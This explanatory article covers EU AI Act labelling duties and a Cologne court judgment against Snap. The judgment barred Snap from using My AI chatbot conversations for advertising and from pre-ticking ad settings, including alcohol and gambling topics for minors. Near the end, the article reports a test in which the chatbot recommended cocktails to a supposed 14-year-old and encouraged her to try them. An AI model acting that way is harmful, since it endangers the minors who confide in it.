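Article 50 of the AI Act covers what consumers see, while the information required by Article 53 is mainly for authorities and other companies. Since 2 August 2026, a company that develops a chatbot has had to design it so that people learn, no later than the start of the chat, that they are talking to a machine. The company can leave this out only where it would be obvious to any reasonably attentive person that they are talking to a machine.

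### Marks and labels on generated content

Article 50 also requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The mark can be invisible to people. It may be information attached to a picture file, a faint pattern in the pixels or, in text, a slight statistical preference for certain words. All of these are easy to damage. A screenshot loses the attached information, and rewriting a paragraph weakens the pattern of words. The Act therefore requires marks to be as robust as is technically feasible. It exempts tools that only help with ordinary editing.

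The deployer has a separate duty to tell human viewers when it publishes a deepfake, though film-makers and satirists may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. It must also disclose when text it publishes on matters of public interest is AI-written, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A breach of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

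The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI privately. Someone who privately makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague therefore does not have to label it under Article 50, although a label would do little to help the colleague. Consumer groups had warned about such deepfakes in 2023.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act before most of it applied. According to the law firm CMS, the proposal would have postponed important transparency duties and dropped companies' duty to teach AI literacy to the people who use AI on their behalf. Providers whose generators were already on the market in August 2026 would have had until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks. Parliament and the Council agreed on the amendments in 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's update on German technology law. They brought the marking deadline for these older generators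 forward to 2 December 2026 and added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. It is too early to tell how many providers of older systems have met the new deadline.

### Where a label is not enough

vzbv has supported labels since the debate over ChatGPT began. It backed the labelling duty in Article 28b in 2023 and opposed any delay to the AI Act in 2025.

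But a label does little for people who confide in a chatbot even though they know it is software, as Replika's users do. Ramona Pop of vzbv saw the same problem in Snapchat's My AI. *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026), a news item from the Berlin digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, reports her saying that the chatbot poses as a friend and encourages people to give it personal data. This creates trust that tempts them to reveal sensitive things, which the company then uses for targeted advertising.

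Snapchat told users that My AI was a generative AI chatbot, so it would probably have met the first duty in Article 50. vzbv objected to what happened to users' messages afterwards. Hesse reports in *Landgericht Köln* (2026) that vzbv wants platforms to have safe default settings. Such settings also protect a 13-year-old who dismisses every notice without reading it.

### Where German consumers can complain

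German consumers can complain to the national AI supervisor about an unlabelled chatbot or deepfake. The government's implementing bill gives this role mainly to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy and telecoms networks. The bill was still before the Bundestag, the German parliament, in March 2026, when Miika Blinn argued vzbv's case for a right to sue before one of its committees. vzbv also wants a simple complaints system, which would be useful because it is hard for outsiders to tell which authority is responsible. The Bundesnetzagentur would handle a missing label on My AI, while a data protection authority would handle Snapchat's use of the conversations.

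### The three practices in Snapchat

vzbv took the conversations to court instead. It sent a formal warning on 24 October 2023 and sued at the Cologne Regional Court (Landgericht Köln) on 22 March 2024, as Rijo reported in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats* (2026). The defendant was Snap Group Limited, the London subsidiary of the American company Snap Inc. and the contractual partner of Snapchat's users in Germany.

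The judgment, Landgericht Köln's *33 O 120/24* (2026), describes My AI as a chatbot based on ChatGPT. People saw a notice once, before they first used My AI, and had to confirm it. According to the notice, My AI kept the content of chats until the user deleted it, and Snap could use what people told the chatbot to improve its products and personalise their experience, "including ads". The notice also warned people not to rely on the chatbot's advice. It did not include a request for consent to the advertising.

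vzbv wanted the court to forbid Snap from using data from these chats for advertising without a legal basis. Its other two requests concerned the app's settings. Under the heading for advertising preferences, Snapchat offered three options, which covered advertising to target groups, advertising based on a person's other activities and advertising networks run by third parties. Snap had ticked all three in advance, and users who did not want them had to find the menu and remove the ticks.

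In another menu, Snap had preselected politics, alcohol and gambling as advertising topics. Users could switch them off to see fewer such advertisements, according to a line above them. The same topics were preselected in the accounts of minors, who may use Snapchat from age 13. vzbv challenged the preselection of alcohol and gambling in minors' accounts but left politics out of its claim.

### How Snap defended itself

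Snap argued that vzbv had sued the wrong company, because only the American parent collected the data. It also relied on its "legitimate interests". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Companies often use this ground for advertising.

A company cannot rely on its legitimate interests to process sensitive data, such as information about a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing such data unless an exception applies, and for a chatbot the obvious exception is explicit consent. For example, a 15-year-old might ask My AI how to tell his parents that he is gay. If Article 9 covers that message, Snap cannot justify using it by its interest in selling advertisements.

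Snap denied processing any sensitive data. It argued that many users volunteered such information and so practically forced it on the company. Snap also pointed to its privacy and safety pages, one of which advised people not to share confidential or sensitive details.

A Snap spokeswoman told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that the company had never allowed alcohol or gambling advertisements to reach minors. If that is true, the purpose of the ticks in minors' accounts is unclear.

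### Why the court ruled for vzbv

On 17 September 2026 the court granted all three of vzbv's requests. It first assessed the chats under Article 9 of the GDPR. Where Article 9 applies and none of its exceptions fits, a company cannot rely on the GDPR's general grounds, including legitimate interests. As Föhlisch explains in *LG Köln*, an article on a legal blog for online retailers, the same holds if a company gathers sensitive and harmless data together. Snap could not justify the whole practice by pointing to chats about football or homework.

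The court found that My AI encouraged people to reveal personal matters, and quoted the chatbot's invitation to ask it all sorts of questions. The page advising against sharing sensitive details did not help Snap's case, because the advice was not binding and most users would never see it. The court also gave weight to users' ages, since teenagers know less than adults about the risks of sharing such information.

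The court also considered it irrelevant whether a user volunteered a sensitive fact or gave it in reply to a question. This part of the reasoning matters most for other chatbots, since people tend to tell them things without being asked. Snap had no explicit consent for any of the sensitive data. For users under 16, according to Hesse, it would also have needed the parents' agreement.

The pre-ticked boxes were easier to decide, because the EU's Court of Justice had already ruled in 2019 that a box ticked in advance is not valid consent. vzbv had brought that case against the online lottery company Planet49. The Cologne court applied the same rule to Snapchat's advertising preferences.

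For alcohol and gambling, the court relied on two treaties between the German states, on the protection of minors in the media and on gambling. The court said it did not matter whether any teenager had seen such an advertisement, because Snap should not have preselected the topics. The spokeswoman's statement would therefore not be a defence even if it were true.

The federal data protection authority and its counterpart in North Rhine-Westphalia had sent the court written opinions, and Rijo reports that the judges expressly adopted reasoning from both. Four days before the judgment, Snap submitted a further brief citing guidance from the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's data protection authorities work together. The court had not authorised the brief. It disregarded the new facts in it and saw no reason to reopen the hearing.

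### A lawyer's objection

The ruling may go further than EU case law requires. In *Art. 9 DSGVO und KI-Chatbots*, an article from the German law firm Löffel Abrar, the lawyer Sebastian Laoutoumai examines how the Cologne court used a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the Court of Justice held that data can be sensitive whether or not the company was looking for sensitive information. Laoutoumai argues that this settles when data are sensitive, but not necessarily when a company counts as collecting them. A user who types a diagnosis into a chat window unasked makes the data available to the company, which may not want them and may never use them.

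He points to an older report by the data protection authority of Saarland, which held that a company does not collect data that others force on it if it does not intend to process them. The question affects many ordinary businesses. For example, a furniture shop's customer may mention a slipped disc in the contact form while asking about a mattress. If that alone makes Article 9 apply, the shop needs a strict legal basis for information it did not request.

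The worry about the reasoning is fair, but it probably does not help Snap. Laoutoumai himself accepts that a company becomes responsible for unsolicited data once it deliberately processes the data further. Snap had said in its notice that it could use what people told My AI for advertising. An appeal court could therefore uphold the order on a narrower ground that would not apply to the furniture shop.

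Snap could still try to show that it filters out sensitive details before it uses a chat for advertising, but reliable filtering would be difficult. A message about Friday prayers or a clinic appointment reveals a religion or an illness without naming either, and the filter has to process the message to detect this.

### What the orders change

If Snap breaks one of the orders, a court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, or detention for members of its board. Each order refers to a screenshot of the notice or menu in question, but German courts also apply such orders to conduct that is essentially the same, so Snap could not avoid an order by slightly rewording the notice. It could still use chats for advertising if it obtained valid consent. vzbv's announcement, *Urteil*, has a headline about minors' data, but the orders on chats and pre-ticked boxes protect users of every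 age.

The orders do not cover My AI's answers. Hesse describes a test in which the chatbot recommended several cocktails to a supposed 14-year-old girl and encouraged her to try them. Snap may no longer preselect alcohol as an advertising topic in her account, but the judgment does not require it to stop the chatbot from giving such answers.

The judgment was not yet final in mid-October 2026. Snap planned to challenge it, according to a *Der Spiegel* report cited by the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie. vzbv can enforce the orders in the meantime if it provides security of €20,000, but it would have to compensate Snap for the resulting losses if a higher court overturned them. Nearly three years passed between vzbv's warning letter and the judgment.

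An appeal would go to the Cologne Higher Regional Court, which has been more lenient about sensitive data. In May 2025, in urgent proceedings brought by vzbv's member Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, it allowed Meta to train AI on the data of adult Facebook and Instagram users. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the permission covers sensitive information, such as health data, that users share on the networks. The case is a weak precedent for private chats with My AI because it concerned posts that people had made public, for which Article 9 has an exception. The consumer centre also had a chatbot case before the Higher Regional Court in Hamm in May 2026.

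### The laws behind the case

vzbv did not use the AI Act against Snap. It based its claims on the GDPR and on the two state treaties. Its right to go to court came from the German act on injunctions and, for the chats and the pre-ticked boxes, also from the law against unfair competition. When it sued in March 2024, the AI Act was not yet in force.

The AI Act would have added little, because Snap had labelled the chatbot and Article 53 does not cover how an app sells advertising. The fault lay with Snap rather than with the developer of the underlying model, which fits vzbv's view in 2023 that some risks are best left to the deployer. The case also lends some support to the consumer groups that called for investigations under existing law in June 2023.

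The EU's Digital Services Act offers some of the same protection by forbidding platforms to show advertising based on profiling to users whom they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. But Snapchat only asks new users for a date of birth, so a 13-year-old can easily claim to be an adult. The European Commission is investigating the platform partly for this reason. A ban on using the chats without consent also protects children who lie about their age.

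An injunction stops a practice but doesn't compensate the people whose chats a company has already used. vzbv can sue for money on their behalf, as it did against Vodafone over a price rise, but data protection claims are harder to bundle. *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026), a note from the American law firm Gibson Dunn, reports that Berlin's highest regional court dismissed a collective action against the platform X. The court held that non-material harm from data protection breaches is not similar enough from one user to the next. For example, a teenager who wrote to Snapchat's chatbot about an illness may be more distressed by Snap's use of the messages than one who only asked about football. The Federal Court of Justice may still take a different view.

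The GDPR may also change. In its package of November 2025, the Commission proposed to recognise developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest, and to add a limited exception for sensitive data that end up in AI systems despite precautions. In December 2025, vzbv commissioned a legal opinion on personal data in AI development. The proposed exception might help a company whose customers volunteer a diagnosis in a support chat. Applying it to a company that wants to use the diagnosis to choose advertisements would be much harder to justify.
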